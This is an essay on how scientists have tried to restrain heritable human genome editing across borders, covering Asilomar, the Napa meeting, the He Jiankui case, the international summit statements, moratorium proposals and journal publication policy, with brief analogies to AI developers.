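# Can scientists restrain a technology across borders? Genome editing and its lessons for AI developers

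## Heritable genome editing and what scientists meant by governing themselves

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo and using it to start a pregnancy. The child can carry the change in every cell, including those that later form eggs or sperm, and so can pass it on to their own children. Since 2015 researchers in the field have tried to stop anyone, in any country, from doing this until they know far more about its safety and the wider public has had a say. They have no legal power, so they rely on public statements, reputation and their influence over journals and funders. These did not stop a scientist in China from going ahead in 2018.

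An agreement to slow down among the companies that train the most capable AI models would face much the same difficulty as researchers' efforts to restrain each other over genome editing, because these companies are based in different countries, compete with each other and answer to no common authority.

### Editing an embryo, step by step

CRISPR–Cas9, the tool that made the question urgent, comes from bacteria. Some bacteria store short pieces of DNA from viruses that have infected them. They copy these pieces into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and the RNA leads a cutting protein to the matching virus when it returns. In 2012 researchers showed that they could supply the RNA themselves and so direct the cut to almost any sequence they chose. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, describes how this works in a fertilised egg, roughly as follows:

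1. Researchers pick a stretch of DNA and make a "guide" RNA whose letters pair with it.
2. They inject the egg with the guide and with a second RNA, from which the egg builds the cutting protein, Cas9.
3. Guide and protein join up, and the guide holds the protein at the matching site.
4. Cas9 cuts the DNA.
5. The cell repairs the cut. Left to itself it often loses or adds a few letters at the join, which can disable a gene. If the researchers have also supplied a template, the cell may copy the template into the gap.

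With older editing tools, scientists had to engineer a new protein for every target. With CRISPR they change only the RNA, so the work became cheap and many more laboratories could do it.

Two things can go wrong with the cutting. The guide does not need a perfect match, so Cas9 sometimes cuts at a similar sequence elsewhere in the genome, causing what biologists call off-target changes. Cas9 may also still be active after the egg has divided, and edit one cell but miss its neighbour. The embryo then grows into a mixture in which only some cells carry the intended edit, a condition called mosaicism. This makes testing unreliable, because the few cells a clinic removes from an embryo to read their DNA may differ from the ones that go on to form the child.

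Even a clean edit in every cell can have unexpected effects. Guttinger gives the example of a DNA segment that helps control two genes. Researchers edit it to change the activity of one gene and unknowingly alter the other.

### Somatic editing, embryo research and heritable editing

Scientists sort uses of CRISPR by whether the change can be inherited. Somatic editing changes body cells in a living patient, such as blood cells in someone with sickle cell disease. The patient can consent, and the change ends with the patient. Schweikart (2019) points out in *What Is Prudent Governance of Human Genome Editing?* that neither is true when an edit can pass to people who do not yet exist. The distinction between somatic and inherited changes long predates CRISPR. *Governing with public engagement* traces it to *Splicing Life*, a 1982 report by a US presidential commission.

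In embryo editing research, scientists use the same tool on embryos in the laboratory with no intention of starting a pregnancy. A Chinese group did this first, on embryos that could not have developed, and in February 2016 the British fertility regulator approved a project by British researchers. The catalogue summary of the National Academies' *Heritable human genome editing* (2020) defines heritable editing, by contrast, as changing the genetic material of eggs, sperm or early embryos "and establishing a pregnancy".

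A rule against heritable editing is hard to police because heritable editing and embryo research look the same in the laboratory. They differ in whether somebody then transfers the embryo to a uterus, which fertility clinics do every day. Research that nearly everyone in the field permits therefore builds the skill that a rule-breaker would need.

### Rules without a state behind them

Self-governance means that the members of a field make rules and apply them to themselves, without the force of law. A state can fine or imprison people who break its laws, while scientists who break their field's rules can be blamed, lose standing or be refused publication by journals. Self-governance also differs from a company's policy, which binds only its own staff, and from advice to governments, such as an expert committee's report to a legislature, which changes nothing until someone else acts on it.

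In practice, self-regulation is mixed with law and other controls. The PHG Foundation's *What does 'good governance' look like for genome editing?* counts both law and informal professional norms as governance. The World Health Organization's 2021 framework, *Human genome editing*, lists professional self-regulation as one tool alongside patents, ethics review and cooperation with publishers. Scientists themselves have mixed views of self-regulation. In interviews for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, an AI expert compared it to putting foxes in charge of the chicken coop, while a biotechnology researcher said the problem was that nobody else could be persuaded to govern the field.

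Scientists have even less power over colleagues in other countries. A researcher in Boston cannot compel one in Shenzhen, and neither can the Boston researcher's university, funder or government. No comprehensive global treaty covers genome editing. International bodies have issued statements and guidance, but according to *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing*, these can articulate norms and depend on each country to carry them out. Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who helped plan two of the field's summits, complained in The Hastings Center's 2023 panel *Towards Navigating Danger and Promise Together* that people worry about scientists shopping for permissive countries yet assume that only national governments can make rules.

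Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the first fight over genetic engineering. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) observed that scientists award credit for discoveries internationally but judge each other's ethics within national boundaries, largely because national publics pay for the work. If he is right, disapproval from abroad will have little effect unless it is tied to something that already crosses borders, most obviously credit.

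### Asilomar, 1975

The belief that biologists can handle such a problem themselves goes back to a conference on recombinant DNA, the joining of DNA from different organisms. The technique was new, and many laboratories used it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside a host. The paper acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated.

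About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the effort, decided the guest list himself. On the last morning the organisers presented a statement they had spent the night writing. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, pushed for a vote on one line: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." The line passed overwhelmingly. Four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the call for the pause.

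The Asilomar conference ended a moratorium, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes the conference as endorsing one. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* replaced the pause with four levels of containment, matched to estimated risk, which ranged from laboratory coats and no eating at the bench to air locks, showers and filtered exhaust. It also called for weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including work with toxin genes and with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The organisers expected to revise all of this as they learned more.

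Federal funding gave the agreement force. The day after the conference closed, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, explains that the guidelines at first bound only research that NIH funded. Other federal agencies then agreed to impose them on their own grantees. Accounts differ on private companies. Johnson says most complied voluntarily, while the National Library of Medicine says regulators required compliance from the few that used the technique. Canada and several western European countries also agreed to follow the guidelines. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, say the European Molecular Biology Organization played a key part in guidelines on both sides of the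 ocean.

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, and none became law. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because NIH could revise them faster than Congress could revise a statute. NIH's revisions nearly always loosened the rules. In 1981 it exempted work with the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. Baltimore and a colleague proposed that year to make all the guidelines voluntary and drop the penalties, but a working group rejected the proposal, and the guidelines stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH money.

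Asilomar is a weaker precedent for restraint across borders than its reputation suggests. The voluntary pause lasted about seven months, in a small field, and a funder was ready to take over. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that researchers could more or less keep this work under control in 1975 because so few people did it, but that the tools are now cheap and widespread.

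### Kennedy's objection

Senator Edward Kennedy called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate. He said the issues went far beyond their technical competence and that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Stilgoe (2023) repeats the remark in an article about AI and notes that a 2017 conference applied the Asilomar model to AI, producing principles that have done little to shape the field.

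The phrase "in private" is a little unfair, since sixteen journalists sat in the room, though they had agreed to file no stories until the end. The rest of the charge is harder to answer, because the people whom the rules would bind had both written them and chosen the question. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the organisers narrowed the subject to laboratory accidents. They kept ethics and biosecurity off the agenda and did not take up the deliberate release of modified organisms. The public reopened those matters later in the long dispute over genetically modified crops.

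Berg and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer replied years later that time had been short and public health more urgent. Schweikart, who reports their reply, considers the conference a success because the participants acted cautiously when nobody knew how large the risk was. Both views have some merit. The narrow agenda is probably a large part of why 150 people could agree in four days. As *Asilomar Goes Underground* observes, they were discussing under what conditions the research should proceed, and had mostly stopped asking whether it should. Whether heritable editing should proceed at all is still an open question, and many of the objections to it would remain even if it proved perfectly safe.

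### Napa, 2015

On 24 January 2015 a small group, mostly biologists and all working in the United States, met in Napa, California, to discuss CRISPR. The group included Jennifer Doudna, one of the tool's inventors, and, forty years after Asilomar, Berg and Baltimore. In March they published recommendations in *Science*. They urged scientists to "strongly discourage" any attempt to edit the human germline (the eggs, sperm and embryos through which DNA passes to descendants) for clinical use, even in countries whose laws might allow it. They also called for continued laboratory research on the tool's accuracy and a globally representative meeting to discuss the issues further. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *IGI bioethics forum addresses concerns about CRISPR research*, the paper led to the first international summit that December.

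Guttinger argues that human embryo editing does not meet the conditions for a temporary ban like Asilomar's. Such a ban makes sense when researchers can study the danger without causing it. Aircraft makers, for example, tested on the ground, with nobody aboard, whether passengers' electronic devices disturb a plane's instruments, and the ban on using them at take-off could then be lifted. The Asilomar biologists could use sealed rooms and weakened bacteria. For embryo editing, experiments in a dish can show where Cas9 cut, but not how a person with the edit will fare at forty.

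Napa also had no equivalent of NIH. A group of Americans was addressing laboratories in countries that paid for their own science.

### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui (He is the family name), a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, used CRISPR on embryos to try to produce children resistant to HIV. One of the women in his project gave birth to twin girls in October 2018. The news broke in late November, days before the second international summit opened in Hong Kong, and it dominated the meeting. A third child from the project was born later. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison.

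### Timeline, 2015–2026

- **January–March 2015:** The Napa group meets and publishes its recommendations.
- **December 2015:** The first international summit, in Washington, comes out against heritable editing for the time being.
- **February 2016:** The British regulator approves CRISPR research on human embryos.
- **October–November 2018:** The twins are born; the news reaches the public just before the Hong Kong summit.
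- **May 2019:** The German Ethics Council calls for an internationally binding moratorium, to be reviewed regularly.
- **December 2019:** The court in Shenzhen sentences He.
- **September 2020:** An international commission of scientific academies publishes its report on heritable editing.
- **July 2021:** WHO publishes its governance framework and recommendations.
- **March 2023:** The third summit, in London, gives most of its programme to somatic editing.
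- **February 2025:** About 300 people gather for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar.
- **2026:** Researchers report new results with base editing, which changes single DNA letters without cutting both strands.

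## Writing a rule at the international summits

The Napa group had asked for a globally representative meeting, and four academies of science held one in Washington in December 2015. Summits in Hong Kong in 2018 and London in 2023 followed. At the end of all three, the organising committee published a short statement on what researchers should and should not do. These statements are the closest thing the field has to a written rule against heritable editing, and people have argued over individual phrases in them since.

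### Three statements

In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the Washington committee wrote that any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had settled the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Any use also needed a regulator's oversight. A footnote defined "clinical use" to include clinical research as well as treatment, so the rule also covered pregnancies started as experiments. The committee found that no proposed use met the conditions, and said the question should be revisited regularly. It encouraged embryo editing research in the meantime, so long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy.

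In Hong Kong, days after the news about He broke, the committee held that clinical use "remains irresponsible at this time". The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) added that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" to clinical trials, meaning the steps and standards by which a technique could move from the laboratory to patients. The committee wanted the pathway to include standards for accuracy and for evidence gathered before any trial, checks on the competence of the people running trials, enforceable standards of professional behaviour, and partnerships with patient groups. It no longer used the phrase "broad societal consensus", but asked for "attention to societal effects" and predicted that public acceptance would vary between jurisdictions.

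In 2023 the London committee left out the pathway too. It wrote, in the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" and that public debate still had to resolve "whether this technology should be used". Its minimum conditions were reasonable standards of safety and effectiveness, legal approval, and rigorous oversight, and they again left out societal consensus.

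| | Washington, 2015 | Hong Kong, 2018 | London, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveners | US National Academies of Sciences and of Medicine; Royal Society; Chinese Academy of Sciences | The same two US academies; Royal Society; Academy of Sciences of Hong Kong | The same two US academies; Royal Society; UK Academy of Medical Sciences; The World Academy of Sciences |
| Committee | 12 people from 5 countries | 14 people from 8 countries | 17 people from 11 countries |
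| Based in the US / in China | 6 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 4 / 1 |
| From outside science and medicine | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Verdict | "irresponsible" | "irresponsible" | "unacceptable" |
| Role for society | Broad consensus on the proposed use | Attention to societal effects | Legal approval; public debate on whether to use it at all |
| Next step | International forum | Pathway to trials; forum | Continued dialogue |

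The people who chose the words seem to have meant no change when "irresponsible" became "unacceptable" in London. The new wording may sound firmer because it condemns the act rather than blaming a person for acting too early. But *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* describes the 2023 verdict as a reiteration of the earlier ones. Baltimore, who chaired the first two committees, wrote it with Robin Lovell-Badge, a British developmental biologist who sat on all three and chaired the last.

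### Whom the statements bound

The summit statements were not formally binding on anyone. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes the 2015 committee as "speaking for itself". The people at the summits had little more say than anyone else. About 400 gathered in London, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit* reports that the statement was emailed to them towards the end, before Lovell-Badge read it aloud. At Asilomar, the participants had at least voted. The Asilomar agreement also got its force from NIH grants, and the academies had no equivalent. The 2015 committee acknowledged that each nation has the authority to regulate activities on its own territory.

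Baltimore and Lovell-Badge claim only that the 2015 statement served as a "guidepost" when they learned in Hong Kong of He Jiankui's project. They could judge his work against conditions that had been public for three years. They concede that the statement failed to stop him and that they have no means of monitoring research worldwide. This is a fair account of what a statement without sanctions can do. Publishing the conditions beforehand still matters, because nobody can credibly punish a colleague for breaking a rule written after the event.

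### A permanent ban or a fixed moratorium

The committees chose to set conditions in 2015 and added a pathway in 2018. They could instead have asked for a permanent ban or a moratorium for a fixed number of years.

A permanent ban is the easiest rule to state and to check, since nobody may ever transfer an edited embryo. Improvements in the technique don't weaken it, and it suits those who think choosing descendants' genes is wrong even if it is safe. But it would disadvantage a small number of couples. If both parents have cystic fibrosis, for example, every embryo they produce will inherit it, and editing might one day be their only way to have a healthy child related to both of them. Scientists who hope to help such couples will not sign a permanent ban, so a ban that relied on scientists' consent would probably have divided them.

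A moratorium offers the same clarity for a limited time, but biologists disagreed about using the word from the start. In March 2015 a group associated with the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body for cell and gene therapy, called germline editing "dangerous and ethically unacceptable" in *Nature* and suggested a voluntary moratorium. The Napa paper appeared a week later. Baylis and Marcy Darnovsky point out in the Hastings Center's *Scientists Disagree About the Ethics and Governance of Human Germline Editing* that it carefully avoided the term. Darnovsky directs the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group that wants countries to strengthen their prohibitions.

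The dispute returned after He's experiment. In March 2019, 18 scientists and bioethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium (Cohen, 2019, *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*). They included two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. Two others, Berg and the geneticist Eric Lander, had sat on the 2015 committee. The director of NIH endorsed the call.

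The group proposed that each government pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, for which "five years might be appropriate". After that, a country could allow a use if it gave public notice, took part in an open international assessment of whether the use was justified, and made sure that its population broadly supported it. A coordinating body, perhaps under WHO, would discuss proposals. The pledge would be voluntary, but Lander said it could be enforced "by international opprobrium".

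Baltimore agreed that editing was not yet safe or medically justified, but saw no need for a moratorium. Having already called such a ban "draconian", he now accused the group of turning the issue into one of semantics. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist in London, said that national laws already amounted to a global ban and worried that a formal moratorium would discourage research funding. Jin-Soo Kim, who had sat on the Hong Kong committee, thought that thoroughly investigating and punishing He Jiankui would deter others better than a moratorium would. Lander accepted that something like a moratorium already existed and called the argument about the word "boring".

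The difference matters in practice, though, because a researcher who believes he has met a list of conditions can believe that he may go ahead. He Jiankui said he had met the conditions. A moratorium bars researchers from going ahead until a set date, whatever they believe.

The presidents of the two US academies and the Royal Society replied on the day the call appeared, in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019). They shared the group's concerns, pointed out that both summits had already called clinical use irresponsible, and offered an international commission to define criteria for judging proposed trials. They neither endorsed nor argued against a moratorium.

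A moratorium with a fixed end date can expire too soon. A five-year moratorium that began in March 2019 would have ended in March 2024, a year after the London committee found that neither the safety standards nor the governance was in place. Governments would have had to renew it or let it lapse, which would have looked like permission.

Perhaps for that reason, the next proposed moratorium was longer. In May 2025 the same Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy proposed ten years. In the Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), Bruce Levine, a past president of the international society, said that the field lacked the tools to make heritable editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The head of the American society added that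 there was no compelling medical need for it.

The three organisations also made more detailed proposals for enforcement, calling for stronger legal prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who broke the rule, and restricted access to the equipment and materials. Many of their members develop somatic treatments, and the organisations warned that premature heritable editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. This self-interest probably makes them more useful as enforcers. The Alliance alone has more than 400 members in 25 countries, including biotechnology companies, and some members may well sell the equipment or materials a rule-breaker would need.

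A rule with neither a date nor conditions can also last. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) traces one that three members of an NIH working group drafted over lunch on 1 April 1985. The final version said that NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA "will not at present entertain proposals for germ-line alterations". It stayed in NIH's guidance, with minor changes, for 34 years, until the committee's oversight role ended in April 2019. However, the rule faced little pressure, because it did not forbid privately funded work and for most of that time hardly anyone could edit an embryo.

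### The 2017 criteria and He's reading of them

Between the first two summits, a committee of the US academies set out conditions in much more detail in *Human Genome Editing: Science, Ethics, and Governance* (2017). The committee concluded that trials of heritable editing needed caution, "but caution does not mean they must be prohibited". Trials could begin in the most compelling cases if researchers overcame the technical problems and the benefits were reasonable in light of the risks. The academies titled their press release *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed for Serious Conditions* (2017).

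The committee recommended ten criteria and structures. Among other things, trials had to have a compelling medical reason and no reasonable alternative, and researchers could edit only genes "convincingly demonstrated" to cause the disease. The work also needed support from credible earlier studies, maximum transparency and strict oversight. The committee asked for broad public input, which is much less than the consensus the summit had required fourteen months earlier.

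*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reports that the German Ethics Council noticed expert bodies moving in these years from calling heritable editing "impermissible as long as risks have not been determined" to calling it "permissible if risks are accurately determined". The older wording left room to refuse editing for other reasons even after the risks were known, whereas under the newer wording knowing the risks is enough to permit it.

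He Jiankui treated the 2017 list as sufficient. In March 2017, a month after the report came out, he wrote an ethics document for the hospital reviewers who had to approve his project. According to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*, the document named the US academies as the authority on the matter. He later told the Hong Kong summit that he had followed their guidelines. The Center for Genetics and Society's *For Rules on Creating 'CRISPR babies' from Edited Embryos* (2019) calls this the second most shocking thing he said there.

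His reading was unfair. The gene he tried to disable, CCR5, does not cause a disease. It codes for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and people have other ways to avoid HIV. The 2017 committee had also written that no heritable edit could meet the standard for a trial without more research. After hearing him speak, the Hong Kong committee found that his study had an inadequate medical reason, a poor design and a lack of transparency, any one of which would have made it fail the 2017 test.

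Some critics hold that senior scientists encouraged He Jiankui anyway. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR babies' experiment?*, note that he spoke by invitation at several meetings on gene editing and claimed that key American and British scientists had influenced him. Much of the evidence for this is his own account, and he had good reason to spread the blame.

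The criteria were flawed because they named nobody to check compliance outside a country's existing system. He Jiankui assessed his own work against them and showed the result to a hospital. Even the summit's organisers hesitated at first, writing in the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018) that whether He's work conformed with the guidance "remains to be determined". They had only just heard the news, so some caution was reasonable, but the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Scandal and the Summit* called the response "grossly inadequate".

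### The 2020 pathway

Lovell-Badge answered that the 2017 report "was focused on principles" and that the new international commission should deal with practical details. Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, told Scientific American that the question was "What, specifically, would you need for a green light?"

The commission had 18 members from 10 countries and reported in September 2020. It concluded that nobody could yet edit human embryos reliably enough to attempt a pregnancy. It also rejected the idea of one pathway for all uses. If a country did decide to permit heritable editing, the National Academies summary says, the first uses should meet four criteria:

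1. The edit prevents a serious disease caused by a single gene, meaning one that leads to severe illness or early death.
2. It changes a variant known to cause that disease into a sequence that is common in the population and known to be harmless.
3. Nobody edits and transfers an embryo that would have been healthy anyway.
4. The parents have no other way to have a related child without the disease, or extremely poor odds. The commission defined poor odds as 25% or fewer unaffected embryos, plus at least one failed attempt to find one by testing.

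The percentage excludes nearly all couples. Two healthy carriers of a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis can expect about three-quarters of their embryos to be unaffected. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant disease gene, such as the one for Huntington's disease, the couple can expect about half to be unaffected. Both couples can use ordinary embryo testing instead of editing. The commission found that it could define a responsible pathway only for couples whose children would all inherit the disease, and for a very small set of others. For those others, clinics would first need a reliable way to tell affected embryos from healthy ones, so that no child who would have been healthy anyway bore the risks of editing.

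The technical standards were just as strict. Researchers would have to show, in a significant number of edited embryos, that they could make the intended change and no other at the target. They would also have to show that edited embryos did not have significantly more new mutations than unedited ones, and that editing had not caused mosaicism, a mix of genetically different cells in the same embryo. Before transferring an embryo, a clinic would also have to sample some of its cells and find the edit in all of them. Because such a sample can miss mosaicism, the standards rely heavily on the earlier experiments.

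He Jiankui could not have cited this list in his favour, because his project fails the first criterion regardless of its data. A precise pathway can therefore restrain people better than general principles do. The International Science Council reproduces the commission's further recommendation that an international body should evaluate any class of use beyond the initial ones.

The National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019) reports another argument for a pathway. George Daley, dean of Harvard Medical School and a member of all three summit committees, said in Hong Kong that if scientists could settle the difficult issues, a rigorous pathway might become essential to prevent irresponsible practice. He presumably meant that people with no legitimate route will look for another.

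Opponents think that setting out a pathway to using a technology settles whether to use it. When academy presidents called in December 2018 for international agreement on standards, J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Arizona State University, questioned in Michigan Public (2018) why one man's crossing of a line made it urgent to agree how to cross it next time. He asked, "Isn't the right question whether it should be crossed?" The commission's own terms partly support him. It said that a pathway did not mean anyone should take it, but also that the societal and ethical questions lay beyond its charge. The academies had therefore given a detailed answer about safety without saying whether the technology's use should be permitted.

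### Who decides that society agrees?

The 2015 committee made permission a condition, in the form of "broad societal consensus", but it did not say how many people had to agree, whether consensus was needed in one country or in all of them, or who would announce the result. It judged that its conditions had not been met, citing bans in many countries as part of the reason. It asked the academies to create a lasting international forum that would include people with disabilities, faith leaders and members of the public, and the Hong Kong committee was still asking for one three years later.

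The vagueness of the consensus condition made it useful to campaigners. As long as nobody could plausibly claim a consensus, the condition worked as an indefinite ban that no laboratory result could lift. Campaigners used it this way in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018), which charged He Jiankui with breaking this provision. He could not answer that charge by arguing about his data, because he had no consensus to point to.

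In a December 2018 editorial in *Science*, the presidents of the two US academies and the Chinese one changed the test from "broad societal consensus" to "broad scientific consensus". Baylis and Darnovsky, writing for the Hastings Center, accused them of reserving the decision for like-minded scientists. By March 2019 the US presidents, writing with the president of the Royal Society, had returned to "broad societal consensus". It is hard to tell whether they had changed their minds or had chosen the word "scientific" carelessly.

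Later texts moved the decision to individual countries. The 18 signatories of 2019 wanted broad support within the nation concerned. The 2020 commission left the choice to each country after "widespread societal engagement and approval", and the London committee required only that the use be "legally sanctioned". Legal approval is easy to check, and a legislature has a better claim to speak for society than a dozen biologists do. But one permissive country is enough to satisfy such a test. The 2015 committee had reasoned that all nations share the human genome and that edits would not stay within any one of them. If that is right, one parliament's approval does not settle the matter for everyone else. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The "Geneva Statement" Calls for Course Correction on Heritable Genome Editing* reports that in 2020 a group of social scientists, ethicists and life scientists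 demanded the return of the original condition.

### The charge of a scientific elite

Kennedy complained that scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private. Critics of the summits make a related charge, that a small group of scientists chose the question and chose one that scientists can answer. For Baylis and Darnovsky, the first question is whether it is acceptable to alter future generations' genes, and how to proceed ethically with heritable editing is secondary. The order matters in practice because if safety is the only stated objection, better tools will remove it, and the prohibition will lapse without anyone deciding to lift it.

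The membership of the committees supports the critics, at least for the early summits. In 2015, ten of the twelve members were scientists or physicians, and the other two were the philosopher Baylis and a law professor. In Hong Kong, ten of the fourteen were scientists or physicians. The Center for Genetics and Society added that the Hong Kong agenda had no advocates for disability rights and few social scientists, and described the meeting as mostly scientists discussing how to proceed.

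The critics are a little harsh on the programme. The National Academies record sessions in which speakers set out Islamic, Japanese and sub-Saharan African views of altering human life, and Hurlbut told the audience that institutions must learn to hear dissent. The critics' objection to the drafting is stronger. The committee, not these speakers, wrote the text, and the Center for Genetics and Society describes visible surprise in the hall when Baltimore read out the passage on a pathway.

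Baltimore and Lovell-Badge reply that universal consensus on such a subject is hard to reach, and that diverse committees wrote the statements after hearing diverse audiences. They add that the statements were always meant to change with the science and public concerns. The committees did become broader. The London summit's committee, listed in the Royal Society's *Planning Committee named for the Third International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2021), included a sociologist, a health economist and the director of a patients' association, and members from Ghana, Tanzania, South Africa and Brazil.

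They do not really answer the complaint about the order of the questions, but the committee came close to conceding it in the London statement, where it treated whether to use the technology as still open. The critics also have a stake in the order, because a group that opposes heritable editing gains more from a debate about whether to do it than from one about how.

### Chinese scholars

*Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance* (2023), by Joy Zhang, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel in Issues in Science and Technology, differs from accounts of the summits, which often cast China as the country with the problem. The first embryo editing experiment, by the biologist Junjiu Huang, caused an international outcry in 2015. Chinese ministries asked bioethicists to investigate, and some officials and scholars wanted to denounce him. Xiaomei Zhai, who directed the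 national medical ethics committee, argued that Huang had broken no national or international rule and that China should defend him. The ministries agreed, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences later co-hosted the Washington summit.

Zhai's argument depended on the distinction between embryo research and starting a pregnancy, which the Washington committee then wrote into its statement. A clear rule protects researchers who follow it, which gave Chinese scientists a reason to want one. Zhai sat on the committee for the 2018 Hong Kong summit, where another Chinese bioethicist, Renzong Qiu, pointed out that China had no penalties for researchers who violated its standards, a weakness that no international statement could fix.

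Chinese and Western scholars also drew different lessons from He Jiankui's case. Zhang and her colleagues, who attended the Hong Kong summit, say that many Western academics asked whether scientific culture in general had produced him. Chinese academics wanted to call him a rogue, because he had deceived the public and broken guidelines that the rest of them followed.

In March 2023, the day before the London summit, a group of Chinese scientists, lawyers and bioethicists led by Qiu and others issued a statement. It condemned He's new gene therapy venture, asked the Chinese authorities to account better for their oversight, and objected to the secrecy around his sentencing. They published it the morning the National People's Congress opened, when the government tolerates little dissent, and Yaojin Peng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences read it out in London on the last day of the summit.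 These scholars took more personal risk for the rule than anyone who drafted it in Washington. But by then the academy was no longer one of the summit's conveners, and the organising committee had one member from China.

### The 2025 Global Observatory summit

The critics then held their own summit. The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, a network of scholars whose leaders include Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 21 to 23 May 2025. No national academy organised it, although the president of the US National Academy of Sciences gave a keynote. Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025) lists the John Templeton Foundation and the McQuillan Institute as its funders.

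Scientists gave a minority of the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns*, and the organisers placed them on panels with lawyers, religious thinkers and campaigners. Most speakers who discussed heritable editing focused on its social consequences, including eugenics. At a side event, disability scholars and others discussed how groups left out of earlier summits could take part on their own terms. In *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), the organising committee argued for "setting aside a science-and-technology first approach".

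The *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement*, the summit's closing text, proposed a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. Four principles would guide the drafting: begin with dignity and the common good, reconsider how innovation distributes benefits and risks, widen the range of questions, and rethink the limits of research. These principles reverse the order of the earlier summits, as the critics had wanted, but they include no guidance on whether or when to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

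The three gene therapy organisations published their call for a ten-year moratorium four days after the Observatory summit closed. The call came from a narrower group with a commercial stake and addressed a narrower question. But journal editors could apply it to manuscripts immediately, unlike a charter that has yet to be written.

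## Refusing publication and funding

Scientists earn recognition mainly by publishing, and a paper in *Nature* or *Science* can make a career in almost any country. Editors who refuse work that breaks a rule take away much of the reason for breaking it, and they can do this without a law. Scientific credit crosses borders, as Fredrickson observed, so a biologist in Shenzhen who wants to publish in *Nature* has to satisfy its editors, whatever the local authorities allow.

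The main weakness of refusing publication is that editors see a manuscript only after the experiment, which for heritable editing may mean after a birth. Refusal therefore deters only researchers who expect it beforehand and care about academic credit. A start-up that sells embryo editing to parents can do without a journal, and the three gene therapy organisations already warned of commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). The leading journals also have to act alike, because one prestigious acceptance would give an author most of the credit the others had withheld.

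He Jiankui cared about credit, so if journals could have deterred anyone, they should have deterred him. He believed he could win a Nobel Prize, according to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018). The Stanford law professor Greely (2019) writes in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* that He Jiankui "expected to be hailed as a hero".

### *Nature*'s policy in 2015

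*Editorial governance in germline gene editing* (Campbell, 2015), presented at the Washington summit, describes how *Nature* and its sister journals handled papers on changing the human germline. Editors considered safety, compliance with regulations, and the state of public debate about altering future generations. A monitoring group of senior editors, including Campbell, the journals' editor-in-chief, oversaw these decisions. The group asked regulatory experts whether a study had followed local and national rules, usually while other scientists were reviewing the technical work. The chief editor of the journal concerned then decided whether to publish.

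By then, several of the journals had received such papers and rejected all of them because the work was technically inadequate, broke local regulations, or both.

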